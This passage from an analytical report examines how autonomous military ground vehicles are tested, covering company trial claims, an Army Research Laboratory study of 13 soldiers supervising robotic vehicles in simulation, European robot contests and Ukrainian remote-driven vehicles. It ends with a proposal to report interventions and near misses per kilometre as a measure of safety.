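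Independent reporting also found some doubt among users. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes a robot with a machine gun at the same exercise and quotes an unnamed US soldier as saying, "We can never delegate the responsibility of the decisions over to a computer".

Other manufacturers' announcements have similar gaps. *ARX Robotics validates GEREON autonomous fleet in major US Army trials* (Singsit, 2026) relays the company's claim that its GEREON vehicles succeeded in a large US Army experiment. *Autonomous uncrewed ground vehicle trials completed in Australia by BAE Systems* (Taylor, 2026) reports trials of a vehicle that can carry a turret. The trials covered remote driving, waypoint following and a mode in which the vehicle detects and avoids obstacles. BAE's announcement does not separate results by mode, so a reader can't tell whether the vehicle did as well by itself as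 with a remote driver.

### Thirteen soldiers in a simulator

An Army Research Laboratory study dated 30 September 2026 examined the people who would supervise such vehicles. For two weeks, 13 soldiers ran a simulated formation of a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and shared drones against an enemy controlled by other people. Military Times reports that the soldiers adapted quickly and coordinated well, and that their self-rated workload stayed stable as the missions grew harder.

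This is encouraging evidence that a few people can handle so many machines, but much weaker evidence that they would catch a dangerous mistake. A supervisor who trusts a machine too much, as the Patriot crews did in 2003, may well find the work easy. A direct test would show the operators some wrong detections and measure how many they rejected and how quickly.

Thirteen people are also too few to show how often a rare error would occur, and the simulation left out field conditions such as mud on the vehicles' cameras. A second study by the laboratory, on reconnaissance, lists trust, communications, shared understanding and mental load as subjects needing more research.

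### Contests in Europe and remote driving in Ukraine

The European Land Robot Trial is a regular public test in which companies and universities take part. The German armed forces set it up after NATO suggested testing uncrewed systems in realistic conditions. At the trial of 15–19 June 2026, Diehl Defence won the Mule event, which is for load-carrying vehicles, for the second year running, according to Shephard's *Uncrewed ground vehicles put to the test as NATO eyes autonomous shift* (2026). A contest lets buyers compare vehicles on the same task, which separate company demonstrations don't. But it only ranks them, so the winner may still be too dangerous to work near soldiers.

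Ukraine has the most relevant conditions, with jamming, mud and an enemy trying to destroy the vehicles. Its forces use uncrewed ground vehicles to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Most of these vehicles are remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, according to an analysis by retired US Army leaders Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, summarised in Military Times.

The Ukrainian experience therefore supports the case for taking people out of dangerous vehicles more than it supports letting software drive. When a remotely driven vehicle brings back a casualty, this shows that the chassis, radio and operator worked, but not that planning software would have steered around a soldier in the grass. Engineers can still learn a lot from these missions, particularly how often links fail and how the ground affects wheels and tracks, and use this to make simulators more realistic.

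### Counting interventions

Trials and field use have provided fair evidence that driverless vehicles can cover several kilometres of rough ground at moderate speed. There is almost no data on how often they would injure someone, though it would not be hard to collect.

Suppose two vehicles each complete 20 missions of 10 kilometres. Observers intervene twice with the first vehicle and 40 times with the second. Both makers can truthfully report that their vehicle completed all 20 missions, but the first averaged 100 kilometres per intervention and the second averaged 5.

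Even this figure needs careful interpretation. A nervous observer steps in more often than a relaxed one, so a falling rate may reflect growing trust in the vehicle. The interventions also differ in importance, from freeing a vehicle from a bush, which takes a few minutes, to stopping one in front of a soldier, which may save his life. Testers can sort them by replaying the recorded sensor data through the driving software and checking whether it would have braked in time by itself.

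Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. Testers could define one as passing within 3 metres of a person at more than walking pace. A vehicle that does this every 50 kilometres would have about 20 near misses in a 1,000-kilometre trial, enough for a rough estimate of the rate and a good idea of the causes. The trial would have to record how far the vehicle drove near people, because near misses can't happen elsewhere.

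Shared events would be a good place to publish such counts. The Pentagon planned one, GroundBreaker 1, for mid-October 2026 at Camp Grafton in North Dakota (Harper, 2026, *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*). If every company there had to report interventions and near misses using the same definitions, an official could compare the vehicles on safety as well as on completed tasks.
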